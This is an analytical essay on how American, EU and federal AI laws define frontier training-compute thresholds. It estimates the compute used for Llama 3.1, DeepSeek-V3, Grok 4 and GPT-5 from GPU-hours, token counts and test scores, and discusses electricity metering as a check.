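A hypothetical company has revenue above $500 million, has never trained a frontier model, and does part of its development in New York. On 1 March 2027 it starts a training run planned at 9 × 10^25 FLOP over 90 days, or 10^24 a day. On 19 May, day 80, its managers decide to add more data. The run reaches 10^26 FLOP on 8 June and ends on 18 June at 1.1 × 10^26, 22% above the plan, an overrun that would be within the EU's error margin.

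On 1 March the company has no duties under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because it intends to stay below the threshold. It becomes a large frontier developer on 19 May, when it has started training and intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold. SB 53 gives it no grace period for publishing its framework. In New York it needs a disclosure statement from that day. Until it files one, the regulator can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day after a hearing, which would total $30,000 if the company files on 18 June. Illinois also requires a disclosure statement, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft, and the company's duties there presumably begin on the same day. In all three states, the transparency report is due when the company releases the model.

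If the chips had done more work than planned without anyone deciding to extend the run, the duties would have begun on 8 June, when the company became one that "has used" the required amount.

Under the 2024 proposal, the company would have had nothing to report on 15 April and would have notified BIS on 15 July, 27 days after training ended. If it had planned 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP from the start, its notification would have been due on 15 October 2026, so a modest error in the projection would have delayed the notice by nine months.

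California and New York do not penalise an honest underestimate made before the run, because developers don't have to file an estimate and the duties depend on what they intend. This is more lenient than the EU's "reasonably likely" standard. A developer who plans 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP and sees a one-in-three chance of exceeding 10^26 does not, in the ordinary sense of the word, intend to exceed it.

An honest error in counting is riskier. Suppose the company never decides to extend the run, and on 10 June its log shows 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true total is already above 10^26. The company is then a frontier developer, and the California Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for its failure to publish a framework. SB 53's good-faith exemption would not excuse that failure, because it covers only statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework. A California State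 Assembly analysis lists the exemption among the amendments that narrowed the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so a court would probably treat an honest miscount leniently. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue faces no civil penalty under this part of the law.

### Early notice and its weaknesses

Using intended compute as a trigger adds little work for developers, who already have to plan their compute to reserve chips and set a budget. BIS estimated that its proposal would take new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year, and it expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. If all 15 had reported, each would have spent about 330 hours a year and needed no new equipment. An intention trigger also makes the state laws apply earlier. In a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP at a steady pace, a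 trigger based only on actual use would take effect a third of the way through, while one based on intention applies from the first day.

Intended compute is difficult to prove. Budgets, chip contracts and training configurations are good evidence of what a company meant to do, but a company can also approve a run in stages. It might authorise 9 × 10^25 FLOP and decide on the rest when it sees how well the model is learning. That is a sensible way to manage an expensive project, and it postpones the legal duties without anyone lying. A developer who intends to train for as long as the model improves may have no total in mind.

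The state laws also count compute already used, which limits what a developer gains by staging a run. The company is covered once the total reaches 10^26, whatever it planned. I would therefore worry less about revised plans than about the count of actual use, which only the developer has. An attorney general can demand records in a lawsuit but needs a reason to bring one. The whistleblower protections in SB 53 cover employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. This may leave out the engineers who run the cluster and know the totals, although California's general whistleblower law still applies to them. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, but a company that wrongly concludes it is below the threshold is unlikely to hire an auditor.

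### Bills in Congress

Federal legislation could replace these state definitions. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would bring the subject of the three state laws under federal law. The bill would base a company's obligations on what its system can do, so compute might matter less. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November.

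An earlier Senate bill, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, uses the same 10^26 threshold but applies it to the compute a model required, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill would make developers submit such models for government testing before release. Because the final compute total is known by then, nobody has to establish what the developer intended.

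Congress does not appear to have received a new bill with a compute trigger between October and early December 2026. The most recent proposal is a private draft that Anthropic shared with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind it would cover developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure and incident reporting. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain while a Republican holds the White House.

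## Planned and logged compute for Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3

The EU and the American states leave the compute count to developers. Erben and colleagues note that few developers publish theirs, and that those who do often don't explain how they reached the total. In 2024, Meta released enough detail about training Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, for outsiders to redo the calculation, and DeepSeek did the same for DeepSeek-V3. Both companies gave their chip use in GPU-hours (one AI chip in use for one hour). An overseer needs a utilisation figure to convert GPU-hours into FLOP, and most of the disagreement between the totals comes from that figure.

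### Meta's plan

Meta had a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and had to divide it between the size of the model and the amount of data. As its engineers explain in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), they trained many small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, found the best size at each level of compute and extended the trend to the full budget. The trend pointed to 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. Small departures from the best size hardly affected performance, so they chose 405 billion. The finished model had trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, 6% fewer than the trend suggested, and the standard formula gives

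6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches the budget almost exactly, which probably overstates how good the projection was. Meta published the budget only after the run, and its other planning figures imply different totals. Training a model with 402 billion parameters on 16.55 trillion tokens would have taken 3.99 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta also scheduled the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters, to fall over 1.2 million steps. At Meta's batch sizes, that many steps would process about 17.3 trillion tokens and take 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Before the run, Meta could have given an overseer any total from 3.8 to 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP and pointed to a document that supported it.

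An outsider would also have struggled to check the recommended amount of data. Meta published the equation it fitted to the small models, but the printed coefficients and the full budget give about 10.5 trillion tokens, not the recommended 16.55 trillion. Rounding the coefficients explains only part of the difference. The equation extends a trend to a budget 3,800 times that of the largest of the small models, so a slight change in the exponent moves the result by trillions of tokens.

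During training, Meta also raised the share of non-English text and mathematics in the data, added more recent web pages and reduced the share of material it had come to consider low-quality. These changes don't affect the amount of compute by themselves, because a token of Spanish takes as much compute to process as a token of English. An overseer tracking compute has to know how many tokens the developer plans to use, but can ignore most decisions about what they contain.

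### From GPU-hours to FLOP

According to the model card, the summary that Meta published with its models, training the 405-billion-parameter model took 30.84 million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips. The two smaller Llama 3.1 models brought the total to 39.3 million. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, the format against which Meta calculated its utilisation. At a utilisation of 40%, the hardware formula gives

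30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 4.39 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 16% more than the estimate from parameters and tokens. Meta reported 43% utilisation on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips and 38% when it trained on very long passages. The two estimates would agree only if average utilisation were 34.5%, lower than any of these figures.

Attention accounts for part of the gap, because the simple formula omits it. Erben and colleagues included it in a more detailed count and got 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP. About 5% of the tokens came in the final stages of pre-training, when Meta lengthened the passages from about 8,000 tokens to 131,000, and attention takes far more compute per token at that length.

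Even a detailed count of operations depends on which pairs of tokens it includes. A language model relates each token only to earlier ones, so about half of the possible pairs need no calculation, but some counts include them anyway. NVIDIA's figure for Llama 3.1 405B, 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP per passage of 8,192 tokens, is 9% above the simple formula's result, about what one would expect if it includes every pair. For the whole run, with all the long-passage training counted at full length, including every pair gives about 4.35 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting half the pairs gives 4.07 × 10^25, very close to the figure from Erben and colleagues. Meta also prevented the model from relating tokens in different documents within a passage, so the training strictly required even fewer operations.

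Lost time could account for the rest. Meta reports that the cluster spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training. If the GPU-hours include the lost time, and it was the full 10%, the hardware formula at 41% utilisation gives 4.05 × 10^25 FLOP, almost the same as the detailed count. The agreement may be partly luck, since the model card does not specify whether the GPU-hours include idle time.

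| Method for Llama 3.1 405B | Total (FLOP) | Above the simple formula |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × P × D | 3.79 × 10^25 | |
| Detailed count by Erben and colleagues | 4.06 × 10^25 | 7% |
| Detailed count with every pair of tokens | up to 4.35 × 10^25 | 15% |
| GPU-hours at 41%, with a tenth of the time lost | 4.05 × 10^25 | 7% |
| GPU-hours at 40% | 4.39 × 10^25 | 16% |
| GPU-hours at 43% | 4.72 × 10^25 | 25% |

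Recomputation can add a third to the operations that chips perform, but it is an unlikely explanation here because Meta's engineers freed enough memory to train on 8,000-token passages without it. Post-training is more plausible. In the model card, Meta counts only pre-training tokens but describes the GPU-hours as the total time required to train each model. Meta ran six rounds of post-training, typically generating 10 to 30 answers to a prompt and keeping the best, and did not publish the compute for this work separately.

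All of these totals are far above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the choice of method makes no difference there. It would matter under a hypothetical cap of 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta would have complied according to the simple formula, but exceeded the cap by 1.5% according to the detailed count and by 10% according to GPU-hours at 40% utilisation. A cap therefore has to specify the formula as well as the number.

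Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method as the main one for regulators because it is simple, works for any training technique, and lets developers keep the model's design and data secret. For Llama, though, it is less precise than counting parameters and tokens. Those counts are exact once training ends, while the hardware total varies by 13% across Meta's own range of utilisation. I would use GPU-hours to catch a developer who leaves out a large part of a run, and the token count to decide a case close to the limit.

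### Interruptions

Meta published a log of interruptions for 54 days of the pre-training run. If all 16,384 chips were in use throughout, those days account for about two thirds of the run's GPU-hours. Training stopped 466 times, or once every 2.8 hours on average. Meta planned 47 of the stops, for reasons such as firmware updates or dataset changes, and the other 419 were unexpected.

| Cause of unexpected interruption | Number | Share |
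|---|---|---|
| GPUs, including their memory | 268 | 64% |
| Software bugs and dependencies | 56 | 13% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned maintenance of servers | 32 | 8% |
| Other server parts, such as disks and power supplies | 21 | 5% |
| Timeouts of unknown cause | 7 | 2% |

The Llama paper puts the GPU share of interruptions at 58.7%, which seems to be a mistake. It lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the total, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The individual counts add up to 419, so the mistake is probably in the percentage.

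The stops were frequent because the chips work in step, so one failure can halt all of them. Software handled nearly every restart, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. If the cluster lost a full 10% of its time, it lost about 17 minutes per stop on average. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the failures reduced utilisation by only about 1%. That would leave less than two minutes per stop, which seems short for restarting a job on 16,384 chips. Meta's "more than 90%" is compatible with either figure, so an overseer should treat 10% as an upper limit on the time lost.

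When a training run is interrupted, chips waiting for the restart add to the GPU-hours but perform almost no training operations. The cluster then resumes from the last saved copy of the model and repeats any steps it had completed after that save. A meter that counts operations would include these repeated steps, but the formula based on parameters and tokens counts each token only once.

A simple plan underestimates how long a run will take because it leaves out the compute used by attention and the time lost to interruptions. At the 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip that Meta measured on 16,384 chips, 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP would take 67 days. The logged GPU-hours amount to 78 days on the same number of chips. A planner who used the simple formula and the measured speed would have reserved the cluster for 11 days too few, even with no increase in the number of tokens.

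### DeepSeek-V3 and the choice of peak speed

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, with 671 billion parameters of which 37 billion are active for each token. The company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 of NVIDIA's H800 chips. The simple formula gives

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP

or about a third of the EU threshold. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours. The H800 is a version of the H100 that NVIDIA modified to comply with American export rules. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, describe slower links between the chips and weaker 64-bit arithmetic as the differences, so the H100's 16-bit and 8-bit peaks should apply to both.

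The 8-bit peak is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, twice the 16-bit one. Zhao and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, also give a fuller count of about 250 billion FLOP per token for passages of 4,096 tokens, compared with 222 billion under the simple formula. The implied utilisation depends on both choices:

| FLOP per token | Pre-training total | Utilisation at the 16-bit peak | Utilisation at the 8-bit peak |
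|---|---|---|---|
| 222 billion (6 × P) | 3.29 × 10^24 | 35% | 17% |
| 250 billion (Zhao and colleagues) | 3.70 × 10^24 | 39% | 19% |

DeepSeek performed most of the large matrix multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic but kept attention, the output layer and several other parts in higher precision, because errors there would have harmed the training. Neither the 8-bit nor the 16-bit peak therefore describes the run accurately. If a seventh of the operations ran in 16-bit arithmetic and the rest in 8-bit, the chip's effective peak would be about 1,730 trillion FLOP/s, and utilisation would be 22% on the fuller count.

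The choice of peak matters most when an overseer has to project the total from the hardware. If the overseer knows the GPU-hours and assumes 40% utilisation, the 16-bit peak gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the 8-bit peak gives 7.6 × 10^24. For chips that run jobs in several formats at once, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak of the shortest format, though they accept that this may overestimate the total. An overseer who applied this advice to DeepSeek-V3 and assumed 60% utilisation, the top of their usual range, would get 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP. The model would appear to exceed the EU threshold, although it used about a third of that amount.

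A better guess at utilisation would have required detailed knowledge of the machines. DeepSeek assigned 20 of the 132 processing units in each chip to moving data, so about 15% of the chip was unavailable for calculation. It did this partly because the H800's links are slow and a mixture of experts sends a lot of data between chips. An overseer who applied a utilisation figure from an H100 run to the H800, which has the same peak speed, could easily have been wrong.

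DeepSeek's GPU-hours may themselves be a projection. The company reports 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and multiplying that by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the reported total of 2,664,000. A logged total would be unlikely to match exactly, so DeepSeek may have measured the rate over part of the run and multiplied it by the number of tokens, which could leave out time lost to interruptions. DeepSeek reports that it never had to roll the model back because training had gone wrong, but it gives no log of hardware failures like Meta's. If interruptions took up a tenth of the run, it occupied the cluster for about 2.96 million GPU-hours.

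After pre-training, DeepSeek used 119,000 GPU-hours to train the model to handle longer passages, first of 32,000 tokens and then of 128,000. The batch sizes imply that this stage processed about 126 billion tokens, 0.9% of the number used in pre-training, but it took 4.5% as many GPU-hours. Each token therefore needed about five times as much chip time as in pre-training. Most of the increase probably came from attention, which the simple formula leaves out.

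Post-training added 5,000 GPU-hours, which brought the published total to 2.788 million. DeepSeek excludes earlier research and experiments from this figure, though a meter would have counted any that ran on the same cluster.

### What a developer can forecast

The two runs provide evidence on five sources of drift. Only a change in the amount of data directly alters the model FLOP. The other four alter the GPU-hours and affect a FLOP total only when someone calculates it from the hardware.

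| Source of drift | Evidence from the two runs | Can the developer forecast it? |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Llama's GPU-hours equal 78 days on the full cluster, compared with 67 at measured speed | Mostly, once the other four are known |
| Utilisation | 38% to 43% for Llama, depending on the stage | Yes, to within a few points, after trial runs |
| Restarts | 466 interruptions in 54 days, costing up to 10% of the time | The average rate, but not individual failures |
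| Data added or removed | Llama used 6% fewer tokens than its scaling trend suggested | No, because it depends on later decisions |
| Chip count | Llama used configurations of 8,192 and 16,384 chips | Usually, if the chips are already installed |

Developers can forecast utilisation much better than outsiders can. Meta built a tool that projected training speed for different ways of dividing the work among its chips. DeepSeek tested its 8-bit method on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before the main run. Even with good tools, some variation remains. Llama's training speed varied by 1% to 2% over each day because midday heat affected the chips. That is small compared with the error an outsider would make by choosing the wrong peak speed for the chips.

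Restarts are predictable on average because a large cluster has many parts that can fail, but that average is hard to apply to a larger cluster. Erben and colleagues expect a hardware failure about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips. If the cluster still lost 17 minutes to each failure, it would lose more than a third of its time. A developer planning a run of that size has to assume much faster recovery, and an overseer should ask whether the developer has tested that assumption on a comparable cluster.

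Events outside a company can also affect its chip supply. DeepSeek designed a network that could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but according to Zhao and colleagues it installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". With an eighth of the chips at the same utilisation, a training run takes eight times as long to reach the same total FLOP, so a notification that assumed all 16,384 chips would give a badly wrong completion date.

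The amount of data is the hardest of the five to forecast but the easiest for a developer to report. Meta could not have known at the start exactly when it would stop training, but its engineers always knew how many tokens the model had processed and how many more they planned to use. Under a rule based on projections, requiring developers to report any change in the planned number of tokens would therefore be more useful than requiring a daily record of chip failures.

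### Other runs

Both runs date from 2024, but newer ones probably have similar gaps, because any large cluster loses time to hardware failures and anyone who estimates total compute from the hardware has to choose a peak speed.

Erben and colleagues compared the hardware and parameter methods across a broader set of models, using a database kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. The two methods gave similar totals when developers had disclosed all the necessary details. This supports the formulas, but developers who publish everything are a small and probably unusual group. The comparison is also of little use for measuring drift, because it compares two estimates of a finished run and omits what the developer expected beforehand.

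## Estimating GPT-5 and Grok 4 from outside

Most leading developers publish much less than Meta and DeepSeek did. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 a month later, and neither disclosed enough for an outsider to apply the standard formulas directly. An overseer without the companies' records would have to estimate training compute as Epoch AI does, from public statements, known hardware, prices and test scores.

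In a mid-2025 survey of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI estimated training compute from parameter and token counts, or from chip counts and training time, wherever developers had disclosed them. For Mistral Large, it combined the known cost of training with a cloud company's prices. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had only comments from Anthropic suggesting a cost of a few tens of millions of dollars, which it converted into a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

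If even the cost is unknown, Epoch AI can infer compute from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that would explain the closed model's score. It uses the median across tests as its estimate. Epoch AI checked the method by hiding the true compute of several models in turn and estimating it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0.

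| Model | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from test scores (FLOP) | Estimate divided by known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |

The error for Qwen2.5 would have put the model on the wrong side of the EU threshold. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the extra compute they use for each answer may change how scores relate to training compute. GPT-5 and Grok 4 are both reasoning models, so estimating their training compute requires other evidence.

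### Grok 4

Epoch AI puts Grok 4's training compute at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It started from the previous model, Grok 3, for which it had calculated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP from the training time, the available hardware and statements by xAI and Musk. It then made an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up training for Grok 4, and arrived at 246 million hours on H100 chips. Epoch AI warns that xAI's statements are "often vague" and that both the GPU-hours and the FLOP total are significantly uncertain, but it gives no interval for either.

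The two figures can at least be compared. At the H100's 16-bit peak and full utilisation, the chip-hours would give

246 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP

A total of 5 × 10^26 therefore implies 57% utilisation, well above the 38% to 43% that Meta reported on the same type of chip. At 40%, the total would be 3.5 × 10^26. If xAI trained in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak, 5 × 10^26 would need utilisation of only 29%. During reinforcement learning, chips usually run at lower utilisation while the model generates answers. If xAI divided the hours equally between pre-training at 40% and reinforcement learning at 10%, the total would be 2.2 × 10^26.

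Another reading of xAI's statements gives a far higher total. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that xAI said training took more than ten times the processing power used for the previous version. If that version was Grok 3, the total would exceed 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 200,000 H100s would need about 22 months for such a run, yet xAI released Grok 4 five months after Grok 3. The claim makes more sense as a comparison with Grok 2, which Epoch AI puts at 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about a seventeenth of Epoch's total for Grok 4. An overseer who knows a company's hardware can reject an implausible total in this way, even without knowing the right one.

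Epoch AI doesn't seem to have changed its estimate much since. In July 2026, a year after the release, it put the total at about 5 × 10^26 and listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The uncertainty hardly matters for the American threshold of 10^26, because if the chip-hours are right, Grok 4 would fall below the threshold only if average utilisation were under 12%.

### GPT-5

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, but does not give a total for GPT-5. OpenAI had previously increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation.

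Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reinforcement-learning techniques then made extra post-training so productive that a developer could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needed only $20 million of pre-training, with post-training still at $2 million.

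This shows that OpenAI could have beaten GPT-4.5 with less compute, but it could also have applied the new techniques to a model of that size. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the post-training data and the compute for experiments to do so. People had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023, and Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst, told Transformer (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*) that he believed OpenAI saw GPT-4.5's coding performance against an earlier Claude model as a "big disaster". So OpenAI probably did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

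The argument is plausible, but its evidence is about OpenAI's incentives. Nobody outside the company has published GPT-5's chip-hours or parameter count. Epoch AI says the tenfold saving is a rough estimate, based on limited data, and varies with the test. No one appears to have corrected the ranking since. The prediction that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5 is hard to test without an estimate of GPT-6's compute.

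Even the compute of GPT-4.5 is unclear. Epoch AI's survey gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, inferred from test scores. But in its article on GPT-5, Epoch AI expects GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than Grok 4's roughly $500 million. If it cost $400 million, then at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, the money would buy 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP, more than four times the survey's figure. The survey's figure is below the American threshold, while the cost-based estimate is far above it.

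Commercial pressure can also make a projection wrong. According to Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training alone if the old trend had continued. If GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, a regulator who relied on that trend would have overestimated by a factor of at least 3.5, even using the higher estimate for GPT-4.5. The main cause would have been OpenAI's response to its competitors, which the regulator could not have predicted from records of chip performance.

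### Compute outside the first large run

A projection of pre-training compute once covered about 99% of the total used to train a finished model. If post-training adds 50% to the pre-training compute, a model pre-trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP reaches a total of 1.2 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold.

The current share is uncertain, and figures from the leading companies do not seem to be public. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training compute, the share before late 2024, it would catch up with pre-training in eight months if pre-training stayed fixed. Epoch AI did not expect that growth rate to last much more than a year, because reinforcement learning would by then take up a large part of the whole budget.

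An outsider who knew exactly how many chip-hours a company had used for reinforcement learning could still be wrong by a factor of 20 about the operations performed, because the chips' utilisation is uncertain. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, had to assume a utilisation for reinforcement learning to convert FLOP into dollars. Their main text gives 5% to 20%, and their appendix gives 1% to 10%.

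Epoch AI asks whether a small model's compute total should include the training of a larger model that generated synthetic data for it. If OpenAI used GPT-4.5 to write training data for GPT-5, a rule that counted the larger model's training would automatically put GPT-5 above GPT-4.5, reversing their ranking. The EU would exclude the larger model's training but count the compute used to generate data that stays private. Outsiders usually can't observe how much compute went into either.

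Repeated updates have a similar effect. Each round of fine-tuning adds compute without a large new training run that outsiders could notice. Erben and colleagues say OpenAI's frequent updates are one reason it is increasingly hard to tell new models from modified ones. An outside estimate made when the first version came out will be too low for the version on sale a year later.

Experiments are a much larger omission. Companies test ideas at small scale, generate data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of final runs, including post-training, with total spending on research compute at three companies. Two of the companies, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

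| Company | Annual spending on research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

Epoch AI acknowledges that the OpenAI figure relies on media reports. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, but that is an underestimate because the researchers could not also remove Hailuo's experiments from the total.

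These percentages are shares of spending. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of FLOP, since chips sit idle more often between small jobs. If final runs take 10% of the spending and achieve twice the utilisation of everything else, they account for about 18% of the operations. A meter covering the whole company would still record more than five times the compute of its final runs. For GPT-5, Epoch AI thinks total development compute probably rose even though the final run shrank, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

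### Estimates for 2026 and the number of models

There seem to be no credible public estimates of training compute for individual frontier models of 2026. In July, the year-old Grok 4 was still at the top of Epoch AI's list. This probably reflects a lack of disclosure more than a halt in growth, because Epoch AI reports that compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

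Researchers have made more progress in estimating how much compute whole companies use. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presented estimates of the compute that five leading developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models). These estimates cover both rented and owned chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). They can show which companies had enough capacity for a large training run, but an overseer would still have to guess how much of that capacity went into a particular model.

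Regulators also need to know how many models they will have to supervise. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028.

| Threshold | Count in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

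They first projected the world's total compute for AI. Past data on training suggested that it would grow 6.3 times a year, and a more detailed analysis of chip supply suggested 3.4 times. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, which produced a median of about 4.1. They then assumed that 40% of the compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

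To divide that compute among individual models, Kumar and Manning assumed that the largest run each year takes between 5% and 50% of it. They distributed the rest according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when each tenfold larger size range received about eight to thirteen times as much total compute as the one below it. Their simulation drew models at random in each size range until it had used up that range's compute. They repeated this with different growth rates and shares to produce the intervals.

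The forecast depends on the weights and assumes that the old pattern continues. Its medians are likely too low, because it uses an Epoch AI database of notable models that omits many smaller ones. On the other hand, some of the models will never come under EU or American law, for instance because their developers offer them only in China.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started from investment in the largest training run instead of total compute. Its median forecast was about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Steady growth between those dates implies somewhat more than 100 at the end of 2028, within Kumar and Manning's interval. Both forecasts use the same database, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

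The existing count is too old to test either forecast. Epoch AI's survey found 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025. To reach Kumar and Manning's median, developers would have to add about 38 a year until the end of 2028. Only two models in the survey were above 10^26 FLOP, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, and Grok 4 brings the total to three. The range for Claude Opus 4 extended down to 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

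A newer count would probably be less certain than the last. Epoch AI rated only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision and gave no total for eight of the models. It could not confidently place another 22 models above or below the threshold. If the largest developers continue to disclose little, researchers may be unable to tell whether the forecasts came true.

Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date. It would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, close to the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues consider suitable for regulatory scrutiny. But a moving threshold requires a reliable figure for the largest run. The threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP if Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26, but 2.2 × 10^25 if it used 2.2 × 10^26. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25, would be covered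 only in the second case.

### Choosing whom to question

Suppose an overseer sets a cap of 10^26 FLOP and estimates a developer's compute from test scores. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and average a factor of 2.2, an estimate 10% above the cap means there is only about a 54% chance that the developer exceeded it. For 95% confidence, the estimate would have to be about five times the cap. No court should penalise a company on a 54% chance, and a developer that exceeded the cap by 10% would face little risk of a penalty based on outside estimates alone.

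The standard of evidence can be much lower for an inquiry than for a penalty, because a mistaken inquiry gives the developer some extra paperwork, while a mistaken penalty could bar it from selling a model. Under the same cap, an overseer could reasonably question xAI about Grok 4, since nearly every plausible reading of the evidence puts the model above the cap. It would also have reason to question OpenAI about GPT-4.5, because the estimates for that model fall on both sides. In both cases it should ask for chip-hours, number formats and token counts, listed separately for pre-training, reinforcement learning and data generation, along with the job logs that support them.

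## Estimated and metered electricity

The chip-hours and job logs that an overseer might request from xAI or OpenAI would come from the companies themselves. The utility that supplies a data centre keeps a separate record, because it meters the centre's electricity use to bill for it. A developer can also project a run's electricity use from the plan, so overseers can compare projections with measurements for electricity as well as for compute.

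### From chip-hours to megawatt-hours

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, set out the usual formula:

E = N × W × T × PUE ÷ 1,000

E is the energy in kilowatt-hours (kWh), N is the number of chips and T is the length of the run in hours. W is the average power per chip in watts, including the chip's share of the power used by memory, fans, network equipment and host processors. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the facility's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches the computing equipment. A PUE of 1.10 means cooling and other overheads add 10%. The average American data centre had a PUE of 1.59 in 2020, while Google's site in Iowa had 1.11.

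In 2019 Google trained T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, on 512 of its own TPU v3 chips for 20 days. The chips drew an average of 310 watts each and the data centre's PUE was 1.12:

512 × 310 × 480 × 1.12 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 85,300 kWh, or 85.3 megawatt-hours (MWh)

Patterson and colleagues give 85.7 MWh, presumably because they used unrounded inputs.

Someone without the measured 310 watts might instead use the chip's thermal design power, which is the most heat its cooling system has to remove. For the TPU v3 that is 450 watts, which raises the estimate to 124 MWh, 45% too high. Thermal design power is a worst case for the chip that most training does not reach. But it leaves out the rest of the server, so the estimate can also be too low, as it is for NVIDIA's V100.

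| Chip | Rated power (W) | Measured average, with share of server (W) | Error from using rated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 280 | 221 | 27% too high |
| TPU v3 | 450 | 283 | 59% too high |
| NVIDIA P100 | 300 | 271 | 11% too high |
| NVIDIA V100 | 300 | 325 | 8% too low |

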